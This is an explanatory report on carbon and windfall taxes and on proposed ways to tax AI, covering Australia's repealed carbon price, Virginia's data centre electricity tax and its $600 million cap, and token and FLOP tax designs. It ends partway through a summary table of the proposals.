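A factory is more likely to buy cleaner equipment if it expects a carbon tax to last. Suppose a furnace costs $10 million and would cut the factory's emissions by 50,000 tonnes a year. With a carbon tax of $20 a tonne, the furnace would save the factory $1 million a year in tax. If the factory expects the tax to last for the furnace's 20-year life, those savings are worth about $12.5 million today at an interest rate of 5%, so it buys the furnace. If it expects the tax to last three years, they are worth only $2.7 million.

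Doubt about whether the tax will last has a similar effect. If the factory's owner sees a 10% chance each year that the government will repeal it, the expected savings are worth about $5.7 million, and the factory keeps its old furnace. In all three cases, the owner pays $20 a tonne at first.

A temporary tax gives people a reason to change when they act. A factory could sell from its stock of finished goods while the tax lasts and rebuild the stock afterwards, just as Californian oil producers could delay production until the windfall tax of the 1980s ended. Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity is also temporary, so it gives their owners less reason to invest in long-lived equipment than a permanent tax at the same rate would.

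### Australia repeals its carbon price

Australia's carbon price lasted from July 2012 to June 2014. Before it began, the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, had promised to repeal it, and he won the election of September 2013. Power companies therefore had good reason to doubt that it would last.

O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014) found in *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions* that emissions from the main eastern electricity grid were 8.2% lower during those two years than in the two years before. Demand fell by 3.8% and emissions per unit of electricity by 4.6%. But demand also fell for other reasons, such as the spread of rooftop solar panels and the closure of an aluminium smelter. The researchers attribute a cut of only 3 to 5% in emissions to the carbon price, which they call a conservative estimate (Mining Monthly's *Despite its demise, the carbon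 price has cut emissions*). Jotzo (2014), in *Study shows Australian emissions cuts were working*, puts the total cut from the carbon price at 11 to 17 million tonnes. O'Gorman and Jotzo thought that doubts about whether the policy would survive had limited its effect on investment.

Some of the emissions cut under Australia's carbon tax was a change in timing, because hydroelectric stations used water in 2013 that could otherwise have replaced coal power in 2015. The tax raised the electricity price, so the stations' owners could earn more by releasing stored water before the repeal than after it. The Conversation's *Repaying the emissions debt* (2014) reports that the stations had been generating at unsustainable levels. In the weeks after the repeal, renewable generation was about 27% lower than in the same period of 2013, and coal generation rose.

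Simple comparisons of emissions before, during and after the tax are therefore misleading. Using up the water made emissions look lower during the tax, and saving it again made them look higher afterwards. The weather also contributed to the rebound in emissions. RenewEconomy's *Electricity emissions jump as carbon price dumped, coal rebounds* reports that wind generation in August 2014 was the lowest for that month since 2011, and that electricity demand had stopped falling.

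*The Effect of Pricing Instruments on CO2 Emissions* (Kraynak, Timilsina and Alberini, 2024) uses a synthetic control to estimate that Australia's carbon price and its support for renewable electricity together cut emissions per person by 7% between 2009 and 2018. The effect weakened after the carbon price was repealed, but the government also softened its renewable energy targets, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the repeal.

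### Canada ends its consumer charge

Canada cut its consumer carbon charge to zero on 1 April 2025 but kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters. The consumer charge had reached C$80 a tonne, or about 17.6 cents a litre of petrol, and was due to rise to C$170 by 2030.

If petrol cost $1.50 a litre, removing the charge would lower its price by about 12%. Earlier research found long-run elasticities of 0.31 to 0.85, which imply that drivers would eventually buy roughly 4 to 10% more petrol than with the charge in place. This is a forecast, not a measured effect of the repeal. The government's full emissions figures for 2025 are not due until 2027.

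Even then, a change in the national total would be weak evidence of the repeal's effect, because American tariffs disrupted Canada's economy in the same year and world oil prices fell. The other provinces can be compared with Quebec, which kept its own trading system, but Quebec's electricity is mostly hydroelectric and its economy differs from theirs. Monthly fuel sales are also hard to interpret, because the government announced the change in mid-March and drivers could wait until April to fill their tanks.

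Any effect on choices about cars and heating will take longer to appear. The Conservative opposition had campaigned for years to abolish the charge, so some households may never have expected to pay $170 a tonne. If so, the charge affected what they bought less than its official schedule implied, and its repeal will also have less effect on what they buy.

### Fear of the next windfall tax

A carbon tax has less effect on investment if investors doubt it will last, whereas a windfall tax does more harm if they expect it to return. A tax on past profits can't change the decisions that produced them. But the government wants companies to believe, before they invest, that it won't tax their profits heavily, and once they have invested, it can raise money by doing so. Economists call this time inconsistency.

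Suppose an oil field costs $100 million to build and will then earn $120 million in today's money, after running costs. Once it is running, the government unexpectedly taxes those earnings at 25%, with no deduction for construction costs. The company pays $30 million and loses $10 million on the investment overall, but it keeps the field open because closing it would mean giving up the remaining $90 million. A second company that expects the same tax won't build a similar field.

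Uncertainty about a levy can delay a field that is profitable on average. If the second company sees a 50% chance of the levy, building now has an average gain of $5 million. If it can wait a year to find out, it will build only if there is no levy, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining $20 million. At an interest rate of 8%, waiting is worth about $9.3 million today, more than building now, so the company waits.

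British oil companies have had reason to worry about such changes. The extra tax on their profits began at 10% in 2002, rose to 20% in 2006 and 32% in 2011, and was back to 10% by 2016, six years before the Energy Profits Levy. Yet investment in the North Sea rose for several years after the 2011 increase, when oil sold for more than $100 a barrel, and fell after the later tax cuts, when oil was cheap. The oil price can easily hide the effect of a tax, so this pattern doesn't show that unstable taxes are harmless. Investment might have risen further without the 2011 increase.

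The effect of fear is also hard to measure because, as Norman and Schlenker point out, there is very little data on what companies expect governments to do. They cite a 2018 study by Merrill, which found that oil and gas companies sped up investment in wells when climate bills emerged from congressional committees. That fits Sinn's theory that owners who fear losing their oil extract it sooner. A company can hurry only if it can finish the work and sell much of the oil before the new policy begins. That is easier with an onshore well than with an offshore platform that takes years to build.

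## What can be measured well enough to tax?

Even a tax that everyone expects to last can do little if the government can't measure what it wants to tax. Faivre and Cen say that the authority must be able to verify the tax base, and that the base must fit the purpose of the tax. If the purpose is to reduce a harm, the base should rise and fall with that harm. From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough guide to the owner's wealth. Inspectors could count windows from the street, so the base was easy to verify. But owners could lower their tax by bricking up windows, without becoming any less wealthy.

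### Carbon dioxide from fuel

Carbon dioxide from fuel can be measured unusually well. Burning joins each carbon atom to two oxygen atoms, so a kilogram of carbon becomes about 3.7 (44/12) kilograms of carbon dioxide. A litre of petrol releases the same amount whether the car is new or old. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) point out in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* that a government can therefore tax the fuel without measuring the exhaust. Grades of coal differ by up to about 11% in the carbon dioxide they release for the same energy, but a separate tax rate for each grade solves that. The main exceptions are oil products that nobody burns, such as tar, and carbon dioxide that a power station captures and stores.

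The government can also collect the tax at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies, because who sends in the money has little effect on who bears the cost. Using figures from 2006 to 2008, Metcalf and Weisbach counted 146 American oil refineries but 247 million registered vehicles. Coal came from 1,438 mines, and the 500 largest gas operators produced more than 93% of the gas. According to the abstract of their paper, *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, a tax on fewer than 3,000 taxpayers could cover about 80% of American emissions, and coverage could rise to almost 90% at a modest extra cost.

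Some of the additional coverage would come from factories. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel. The limestone emissions are proportional to the lime in the product, and the country had only 116 cement plants. Metcalf and Weisbach propose adding sources until the benefit of including one more no longer exceeds the cost of measuring and taxing it.

### Methane leaks and farms

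Methane is harder to tax because the amount that leaks depends on equipment and maintenance as well as on how much gas a company produces. In aerial surveys of six American oil and gas regions, estimated leaks ranged from under 1% to almost 10% of the gas produced. Metcalf and Weisbach thought taxing leaks from gas fields was unrealistic and suggested rules on equipment instead. Measurement has improved since then, but estimates still differ. The International Energy Agency cites two measurement-based studies of methane from the same American operations, one estimating about 21 million tonnes and the other about 15 million.

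In 2022 the US Congress passed a charge on methane from large oil and gas facilities, based on the emissions they report to the Environmental Protection Agency. These reports greatly undercount real emissions, according to Resources' *Accurately Quantifying Super Emitting Leaks Is Key for the Methane Fee*. Suppose a company leaks 1,000 tons a year, but the official method estimates only 400 because it multiplies the number of valves by a standard leak rate. If the company fixed 300 tons of leaks, the estimate might not change. At $1,500 a ton, the repairs would save the company $450,000 if the charge were based on actual emissions, but nothing if it were based on the unchanged estimate.

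Exemptions would have narrowed the charge further. The agency estimated that of 2,112 facilities reporting emissions, only about 364 would have had to pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026). They would have paid for emissions equal to about 0.3% of the national total. Congress has since postponed the charge from 2024 to 2034, and in September 2025 the agency proposed suspending until then the reports needed to calculate it.

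Parry, Black and colleagues (2022) suggest in *How to Cut Methane Emissions* that where nobody monitors leaks, governments could tax a company's output multiplied by an assumed leak rate, with a rebate if the company proves that its own rate is lower. If the assumed rate is 2%, a company that proves it leaks 0.5% pays a quarter of the full tax. A company that leaks 5% won't report its rate and will pay as if it leaked 2%, so the assumed rate has to be fairly high to give the worst polluters much reason to improve.

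Farm emissions are even harder to measure. Fields release nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, in amounts that depend on soil, fertiliser, drainage and ploughing, and nobody can measure it field by field. A government could tax artificial fertiliser, but Metcalf and Weisbach warn that farmers might spread manure instead, which also releases the gas. For methane from cattle, they suggest a tax per animal, with a lower rate for farmers who prove they use feed that reduces emissions. A single worldwide rate would be very inaccurate. Parry and colleagues report that producing a kilogram of protein from cattle releases methane equivalent to 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide in eastern Europe and 200 in sub-Saharan Africa.

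### Excess profit

A tax on excess profit is meant to raise money, so it doesn't have to track a harm. However, the tax office must separate excess profit from normal profit, and company accounts don't report normal profit. The office can audit a company's total profit, but it has to assume what rate of return is normal. Suppose an AI company has invested $10 billion and earns $1.5 billion in a year. If investors normally require a return of 8%, $700 million of the profit is excess. At 12% the excess is $300 million, and at 15% there is none.

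The right percentage also depends on risks that are no longer visible. If three out of four similar companies fail, the survivor has to earn back the money invested in all four before investors as a group break even. Its profit can look excessive even though nobody would have invested for less.

For a company with several businesses, the tax office would also have to separate AI profits from the rest. Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to report these profits separately or put their AI work in a subsidiary. But the parent company could move profit out of the subsidiary by charging it more for servers or data.

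### Five ways to measure AI

A government that wants to tax AI activity could measure the electricity that data centres use, the chips that companies buy or the server time they rent. It could also count FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform) or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each of these misses something:

| Tax base | Who holds the record | What it misses | How a firm could pay less without reducing the harm |
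|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre electricity | The utility that reads the meter | How clean the power is, and what the computers are doing | Move the work to an untaxed place |
| Chips sold | Chip makers and importers | Existing chips, and how heavily a firm uses each one | Use chips in a data centre abroad |
| Server time | Cloud companies | Work in a firm's own data centre | Build servers instead of renting them |
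| FLOP | The firm, or its cloud company | What the calculations achieve | Find a method that gets the same result with fewer |
| Tokens | The firm that sells access to the model | Training, and models that firms run for themselves | Split the same text into fewer tokens |

How well each base tracks the harm depends on which harm the government wants to address. Electricity is a reasonable base for addressing strain on the grid, but a poor one for addressing the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon. Tokens track how much work AI does for its users more closely than how much power it needs.

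Electricity is the easiest of the five to verify. A meter records the electricity used for both training and inference (running a finished model for users), even if the AI company owns the data centre. If the data centre generates its own power, the law would have to require a meter there too.

A kilowatt-hour from a wind farm does less damage than one from a coal plant. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, object that a flat tax on data centres' electricity would unfairly penalise those that use clean power. A carbon price on power stations would target the pollution more precisely. Water poses the same problem. Faivre and Cen note that a gallon matters more in a dry region than in a wet one.

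Advanced chips are also fairly easy to count, because few companies make them. But a chip tax is charged on the purchase, regardless of how much the chip is used. Bornstein and Bedi value an Nvidia H100 chip at $30,000. A 10% tax would add $3,000 whether the chip ran constantly for five years or sat in a warehouse. Once a company had paid, the tax would give it no reason to use the chip less.

Cloud companies already bill for server time, but the amount of computing done in an hour depends on the chip. If a new chip does three times as much work in an hour as an old one, a fixed hourly tax falls by two-thirds for each unit of work. A tax set as a percentage of the rental price would partly correct for this, because better chips cost more to rent. But a firm that uses its own servers pays no rent. Faivre and Cen therefore say that a tax covering internal use would have to be a fixed amount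 per unit, which brings back the problem with faster chips.

FLOP have no equivalent of an electricity meter. An auditor could estimate them from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) if the chips average 35% of that speed, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ if they average 45%. The company knows the percentage much better than the tax office does. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order used FLOP cutoffs to identify models that needed closer attention. An error of this size matters under those rules only if a model is near the cutoff, but it would change every bill under a tax on FLOP.

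### Counting tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research into a token tax, which companies would pay when they sell the use of a model. They acknowledge that tokens are not a standard unit. Each family of models can have its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and the count also depends on the language. If one model splits a paragraph into 100 tokens and another splits it into 130, a fixed tax per token is 30% higher for that paragraph on the second model. Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different model families and languages.

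They also describe the tax as a percentage of what the provider bills, which makes the token count less important. If a company splits the same text into half as many tokens and doubles the price of each, the customer's bill and the tax stay the same. However, a percentage tax weakens one of their arguments for taxing tokens instead of FLOP. They say that if a company found a way to produce 1,000 tokens with half the FLOP, a FLOP tax would fall by half but a token tax would stay the same, as it should if the text replaces as much human work as before. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax would also fall by half if competition halved the price.

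Companies would have a reason to report too few tokens. Some are easy to hide, because many models generate long passages of reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company that runs the model should check the count in up to three steps:

1. **Outside checks.** The cloud company compares the reported count with its own records, without looking inside the model. Researchers might help by finding ways to mark generated text, to estimate hidden reasoning from questions and answers, or to count tokens inside secure hardware.
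2. **Standard rates.** If the outside checks fail, the company pays for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses, an idea borrowed from Norway. Somebody would have to keep the averages up to date and confirm which model the company had actually run.
3. **Full inspection.** If that fails too, the company has to show auditors how the model generated its answers.

Irwin and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now the tax would need full inspections. They would prefer to use those only as a last resort, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

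Standard rates have the same weakness as an assumed methane leak rate. If the standard is 1,000 tokens an answer, a company whose model uses 3,000 would pay less tax by failing the outside checks and being charged for 1,000.

For a percentage tax, much of this checking may be unnecessary. A tax office could audit the company's invoices, as it does for sales taxes. The invoices would contain evidence if the company had charged for more tokens than it reported. They are less useful when a company includes AI in a subscription to other software, or gives it away and earns money from advertising.

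### Firms that run their own models

If a firm downloads a published model and runs it on its own computers, it buys no tokens and rents no servers, so invoices and cloud records won't show how much it uses the model. Faivre and Cen suggest that a low tax on AI services would rarely push ordinary companies into developing their own AI, because development is expensive. They are probably right about building a model, but a company that downloads one avoids most of that cost.

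Irwin and colleagues suggest tracing these firms through their hardware. They cite a proposal for an international registry of advanced chips and want research into chips that can securely report how their owners use them. A registry could show who has enough chips to run a large model, but not how many tokens the model produces. It would also miss small models that run on ordinary computers.

Large technology companies may use AI without a sale at any stage. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres and develops models, so it can use its own chips and servers to run a model for its own staff. Irwin and colleagues say that a company that both runs the servers and develops the model should meet the same auditing requirements as two separate companies. But the company would then be checking its own figures, so the tax office would need an independent auditor or another record,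 such as electricity meter readings.

### AI, other computing and thresholds

Most of these records also cover computing that has nothing to do with AI. A utility knows how much electricity a data centre uses but not which programs it runs. Even with full access, it would be hard to separate AI use from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine's results counts as AI use if those results later help to train a model. A tax on all data centres would avoid the question but would also apply to online banking and video calls.

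Another option is to use a firm's advertising to decide what to tax. If a company tells customers that it sells AI, the government could tax everything the company does in data centres. This would be simple to administer, and it would discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they use. But it would also reward companies for dropping the word "AI" from their advertising while selling the same product.

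Governments may also want to exempt small firms, but an exemption gives large firms a reason to look small. Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds based on training compute or model size are "brittle and invite restructuring around the cutoff". The American oil tax of 1980 set different rates for different kinds of oil, which gave producers a similar reason to seek a lower-taxed category.

Suppose a government charges $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP used in training, but only on models that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the tax applies to the whole amount once a model passes that threshold, going from 0.99 × 10²⁵ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP adds $10.1 million in tax, and many developers would stop just below the threshold. If the tax applies only to the FLOP above the threshold, the same increase adds $100,000, and developers have much less reason to stop.

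The second design doesn't prevent splitting. If each firm can use 10²⁵ FLOP tax-free, a developer that uses 4 × 10²⁵ owes $30 million, while four firms that share the work equally owe nothing. The law can treat firms with the same owner as one, but it is harder to decide how to tax a model that one company trains and an unrelated company trains further. Taxing the second company on any training it does could discourage useful improvements, such as adapting a general model for a hospital.

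### Why compute is a weaker measure than carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whether it comes from an ambulance or a private jet, but the effects of computing depend on what people use it for. The same 10²⁰ FLOP could help a laboratory search for a new drug or a criminal write fraudulent emails. A tax on compute charges both equally, so it can't encourage people to switch from harmful uses to beneficial ones in the way a carbon tax encourages a power company to switch from coal to gas.

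The relationship between compute and harm also changes as methods improve. If a driver buys a car that uses half as much petrol per kilometre and drives the same distance, the carbon tax and the emissions both fall by half. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the FLOP, the tax falls by half, but the model is just as capable and any danger from its abilities is unchanged. The strain on the grid does fall, so a compute tax works better for harms from electricity use than for harms from the model's abilities.

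Such improvements can be large. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of their training and running costs despite limited access to the best chips. They also report that Google has cut the emissions from each prompt more than thirtyfold, so a tax based on old figures for a typical prompt would soon be far too high.

A fixed FLOP threshold would become outdated in a similar way. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, after three years 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 8 × 10²⁵. A government worried about capable models would have to keep lowering the threshold. It would also need a separate measure of what models can do to decide how far to lower it.

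## Which taxes on AI exist or have been proposed?

In July 2026, Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centres use. Most other taxes on AI are still bills or academic proposals. Some are meant to raise money or share out the gains from AI, while others are meant to change what AI companies do. People who mainly want revenue usually try to leave AI development untaxed.

### Virginia's electricity tax

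The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), a clause of the state budget, charges data centres 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and owes about $9.6 million.

The tax covers data centres with equipment for at least one megawatt of power, except those that mainly provide internet access or other communications services. Whoever pays the electricity bill owes the tax, and the utility has to list it on a separate line. A data centre that generates its own power has to report that power to a state agency and pay the same rate on it.

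The law firm Greenberg Traurig infers in its summary, *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), that lawmakers mainly had AI in mind, because the tax has an exception for internet providers. But the definition doesn't mention AI, so the tax applies regardless of what the computers are used for.

The tax also makes no exception for wind or solar power that a data centre generates itself. Greenberg Traurig concludes, mainly from the limit on revenue and the tax's two-year life, that lawmakers wanted to balance the budget rather than discourage data centres. That seems right, because a tax meant to reduce pollution would have charged less for clean power, and one meant to relieve the grid would have charged less for power generated on site.

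The first payments of Virginia's tax on data centre electricity, for July and August, came to about $26 million, but the state had expected about $100 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to an average draw of about 1,600 megawatts. A legislative report put the industry's demand at roughly 5,050 megawatts in 2024 (News From The States, 2026, *Virginia has a new two-year budget*). Data centres are very unlikely to have cut their use by two-thirds, so late or missing payments are a better explanation for the shortfall. Officials were still "optimistic" about raising $600 million a year (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*).

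### The $600 million cap

The state can put no more than $600 million a year from the tax into its general fund. It reaches that limit when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, an average draw of about 6,200 megawatts. The state refunds anything above the limit in the following financial year, minus its administrative costs and without interest, in proportion to the tax each operator paid. In Greenberg Traurig's example, the state collects $650 million, and an operator that paid 1% of the total gets back 1% of the $50 million excess, or $500,000.

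Once the industry uses more than 54.5 terawatt-hours of electricity, further growth in use does not raise its total tax bill. If every operator then used 10% more electricity, each would pay more at first but get the full increase back, apart from administrative costs.

A single operator still has a reason to use less. Suppose it uses q kilowatt-hours out of a total of Q, so its share is s = q/Q. After refunds it pays $600 million × q/Q. If it uses one more kilowatt-hour, both q and Q rise by one, and its bill rises by

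($600 million / Q) × (1 − s)

A large operator faces a lower rate than a small one because its extra use slightly reduces the average tax on all the electricity it was already using. The table gives the tax on one more kilowatt-hour, after refunds:

| Total use by data centres | Very small operator | Operator with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 terawatt-hours | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Just above 54.5 | 1.1 cents | 0.88 cents |
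| 80 | 0.75 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 109 | 0.55 cents | 0.44 cents |

The tax rate therefore falls as the industry grows, even though the strain on the grid rises. At the end of 2025, the utility Dominion had requests for large new connections totaling 70,000 megawatts. If a tenth of that were added to the 2024 demand and ran constantly, the average tax after refunds would be under 0.6 cents. However, much of that capacity is unlikely to be running before the tax expires in 2028.

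The cap also limits the state's own financial interest in data centre growth. The revenue helps lower health insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians, and Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built. The warning is reasonable below the cap, where each extra terawatt-hour brings the state $11 million. Once the cap is reached, the state gains nothing more from this tax, although it would still lose money if enough data centres left.

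Cornett, a Republican lawmaker, wants to give the money to household electricity customers instead. State Senate leaders think his bill is unlikely to pass, according to Beyer (2026), in *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state’s*. The payments would compensate households for higher electricity bills, but the data centres would owe the same tax and have the same reasons to use less.

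### A tax break worth three times as much

Virginia kept an older sales tax exemption for data centre equipment. It saves data centres about $1.9 billion a year, roughly three times the maximum the state can keep from the electricity tax. Spread over 54.5 terawatt-hours, the exemption is worth about 3.5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

The sales tax exemption makes servers cheaper to buy and the electricity tax makes them more expensive to run, so the two measures affect different decisions. A company that replaces its old chips with more efficient ones benefits from the exemption and also pays less electricity tax. But a typical company deciding whether to build a new data centre in Virginia would still save more in sales tax than it would pay in electricity tax.

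Legislative audit staff found that Virginia's data center tax exemption returned 22 cents of state revenue for each dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). If that ratio still holds, the exemption costs the state about $1.5 billion a year after counting the extra taxes it brings in.

The state Senate wanted to end the exemption. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that this would amount to breaking a contract and could harm the state's business climate (E&E News, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). The Senate then suggested an impact fee to offset the industry's environmental damage (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*), before the two sides agreed on the electricity tax. Senators have promised to keep fighting the exemption, which dates from 2010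 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk*). The budget set up a group to study how to phase it out, and lawmakers return to the subject in January.

Virginia has less reason to fear losing data centres if other states are also cutting their tax breaks. Maine has repealed its exemption, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs, according to Greenberg Traurig. Governors or governors-elect in Wisconsin and the four states around Indiana have paused exemptions or backed efforts to reduce them (Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?*).

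Ohio has also tried to limit data centres' effect on other customers through a grid charge rather than a tax. Faivre and Cen describe a rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts must pay for at least 85, so cutting its use from 80 to 60 doesn't reduce the charge. The rule gives companies a reason to reserve only the capacity they need, so that other customers don't pay for unused power lines, but it does little to reduce the companies' electricity use.

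### Federal plans for data centres

Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, has introduced a bill for a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres above one megawatt, including electricity they generate themselves. Salinas's office expects the tax to raise about $1.76 billion a year, according to Techstrong.it. That estimate implies that American data centres use about 176 terawatt-hours a year. Companies could not avoid a national tax by moving from Virginia to Ohio, though they might still move some work abroad.

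The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax what data centre operators receive for their services at a "low single-digit rate". Like a tax on electricity, it would apply whether or not the operator made a profit. The plan would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't serve the largest companies, and small in-house IT departments at businesses that don't sell AI or cloud services.

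To cover computing that the largest companies do for themselves, the staff would estimate minimum receipts by adding a profit margin to costs, including electricity, wages and part of the price of the equipment. Suppose a company's costs are $900 million a year, the margin is 20% and the tax rate is 3%. The company would owe 3% of $1.08 billion, or about $32 million, unless its actual receipts were higher. When the minimum applied, the tax would work like a 3.6% charge on the cost of running the data centre, and a company that did the same computing more cheaply would pay less tax.

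All but the largest companies would get relief for equipment that was in use before 2024. A data centre with $1 million of such equipment and $4 million of newer equipment would have its tax cut by 20%. The American oil tax of 1980 did the opposite, charging the most for oil from existing fields because companies would probably produce it anyway. Taxing new data centres more heavily does more to discourage construction, because a company can cancel a planned data centre more easily than it can close one it has already built. The staff argue that demand is too strong for the tax to end the boom, citing the largest cloud companies' spending of about $700 billion on data centres this year.

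The plan would also stop new data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment immediately. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, an immediate deduction for $1 billion of servers saves $210 million. Deducting the cost in five equal yearly parts, starting immediately, would reduce the value of that saving to about $181 million at an interest rate of 8%. Losing the immediate deduction would raise the after-tax cost of the servers by about $29 million, or 3% of their price, which could matter as much as the new tax.

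Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, whereas most other federal rules on AI would need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. This makes a tax easier to enact, but it still needs majority support.

### Sharing the gains from AI

Governments get much of their money from taxes on work, so they could lose revenue if AI replaces workers. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, whose 2025 analysis Irwin and colleagues build on, express this with a formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the economy:

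highest labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and the capital share rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum falls from about 46% of GDP to 18%.

As long as people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to replace the lost revenue by taxing consumption. Irwin and colleagues follow them by applying their token tax only to final use. Suppose an AI company spends $100 million running its own models to write software and produce training data for the next model. A 10% tax on all use would add $10 million to the cost of development. If the tax applied only to final use, it would add nothing to that cost, and a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay $2 in tax. Taxing the subscription could still reduce development indirectly,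 by making AI less profitable to sell, but it wouldn't favour one way of building a model over another.

Exempting business use from a token tax helps protect AI development, but it also protects much of the automation that worries people about AI. Irwin and colleagues also want to remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers. But they say a chatbot that one business sells to another would not be taxed, so an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI might owe no token tax.

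Taxing the customer would also let countries without large data centres or AI companies collect money when their residents use AI, and a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public investment fund. If a company with 90 million shares issued 10 million more to the fund, the public would own a tenth of the company, and the company's computing costs would stay the same. This tax gives a company no reason to train fewer models, because the amount doesn't depend on what the company does afterwards. That changes if investors expect a second tax, or if they anticipate the first one before they invest.

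Other plans are less specific. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an American Equity Fund to distribute the gains from owning AI capital, and a recent OpenAI policy paper revived the idea. Either fund's effect on investment would depend on what each company's contribution was based on.

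O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. That is now over $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. Investors would know the terms before putting in money, unlike the companies that had invested in the North Sea before Britain's 2022 levy. The promise would also cost companies little to make while such profits remain unlikely. But companies that didn't sign would owe nothing, and a company that did sign would have a strong reason to escape the agreement once it had a trillion dollars at stake.

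### Changing what AI companies do

A tax on compute applies to training as well as use, so it covers AI development, which a tax on final use does not. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as high for a tax on FLOP and low for a tax on tokens. They count this as a reason to favour the token tax, but someone who wanted to slow AI development would count it as a reason to favour the FLOP tax.

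A tax on training data could discourage companies from using people's work or personal information. Faivre and Cen report that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 240 billion tokens of text, and Meta's later Llama 3 on 15 trillion. At $1 per million tokens, OpenAI would have owed $240,000 in tax and Meta $15 million. If all data were taxed at the same rate, the tax would be the same for text from a copyrighted novel as for text from an old government report, so a tax meant to protect authors would need a higher rate for work used without permission.

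In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, the law professor Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes taxing the harm more directly. Governments would score each AI program on problems such as false statements, copyright infringement and racial bias, then set its income tax rate according to its scores. Companies would put each program in a separate subsidiary, so that the scores of Google's AI, for example, wouldn't affect the tax on its other business. To encourage this, the law would make the parent company fully liable for harm caused by any program it didn't separate. Like Irwin and colleagues, Avi-Yonah would let countries tax according to where the users are.

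Because the rate applies to income, a program that lost money would owe nothing however many false statements it made, and its parent could shift profit out of it to create a loss. A fixed charge for each measured harm would avoid this problem, if the scores were reliable enough.

Avi-Yonah also says an ideal tax of this kind would raise no revenue, because it would eliminate the harm. That conflicts with another purpose Faivre and Cen suggest for AI taxes, to give regulators a steady income. An agency that relied on a tax on false statements would lose its budget as AI became more accurate.

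The legal scholars Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, start from a different uncertainty, whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. In their economic model, a tax suited to one of these outcomes does large harm if the other occurs. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. They would do this through a national sales tax on the use of AI, with an independent body setting the rate according to wages or AI-caused unemployment. They would also make the tax system treat labour and capital equally.

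For example, if the rate were twice the percentage fall in real wages, customers would pay a 4% tax on AI when wages fell by 2% and get a 2% subsidy when wages rose by 1%. A single company has little influence over national wages, so it can do little to lower its own rate. Of the policies compared in the model, only this rule improved welfare in both cases.

The rule would be harder to run in practice because real wages also fall in a recession or when oil prices jump. The independent body would have to estimate what wages would have been without AI, and nearly every worker may have some contact with AI, which would leave few good comparison groups. The tax would also respond only after wages had fallen, and it would subsidise AI while wages were rising, even if the models posed other dangers.

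This table lists the main proposals and the stage each has reached:

| Proposal | What it would tax | Main purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tax | Data centre electricity | Revenue | In force until June 2028 |
| Salinas's bill | Data centre electricity | Revenue | Introduced in 2026 |
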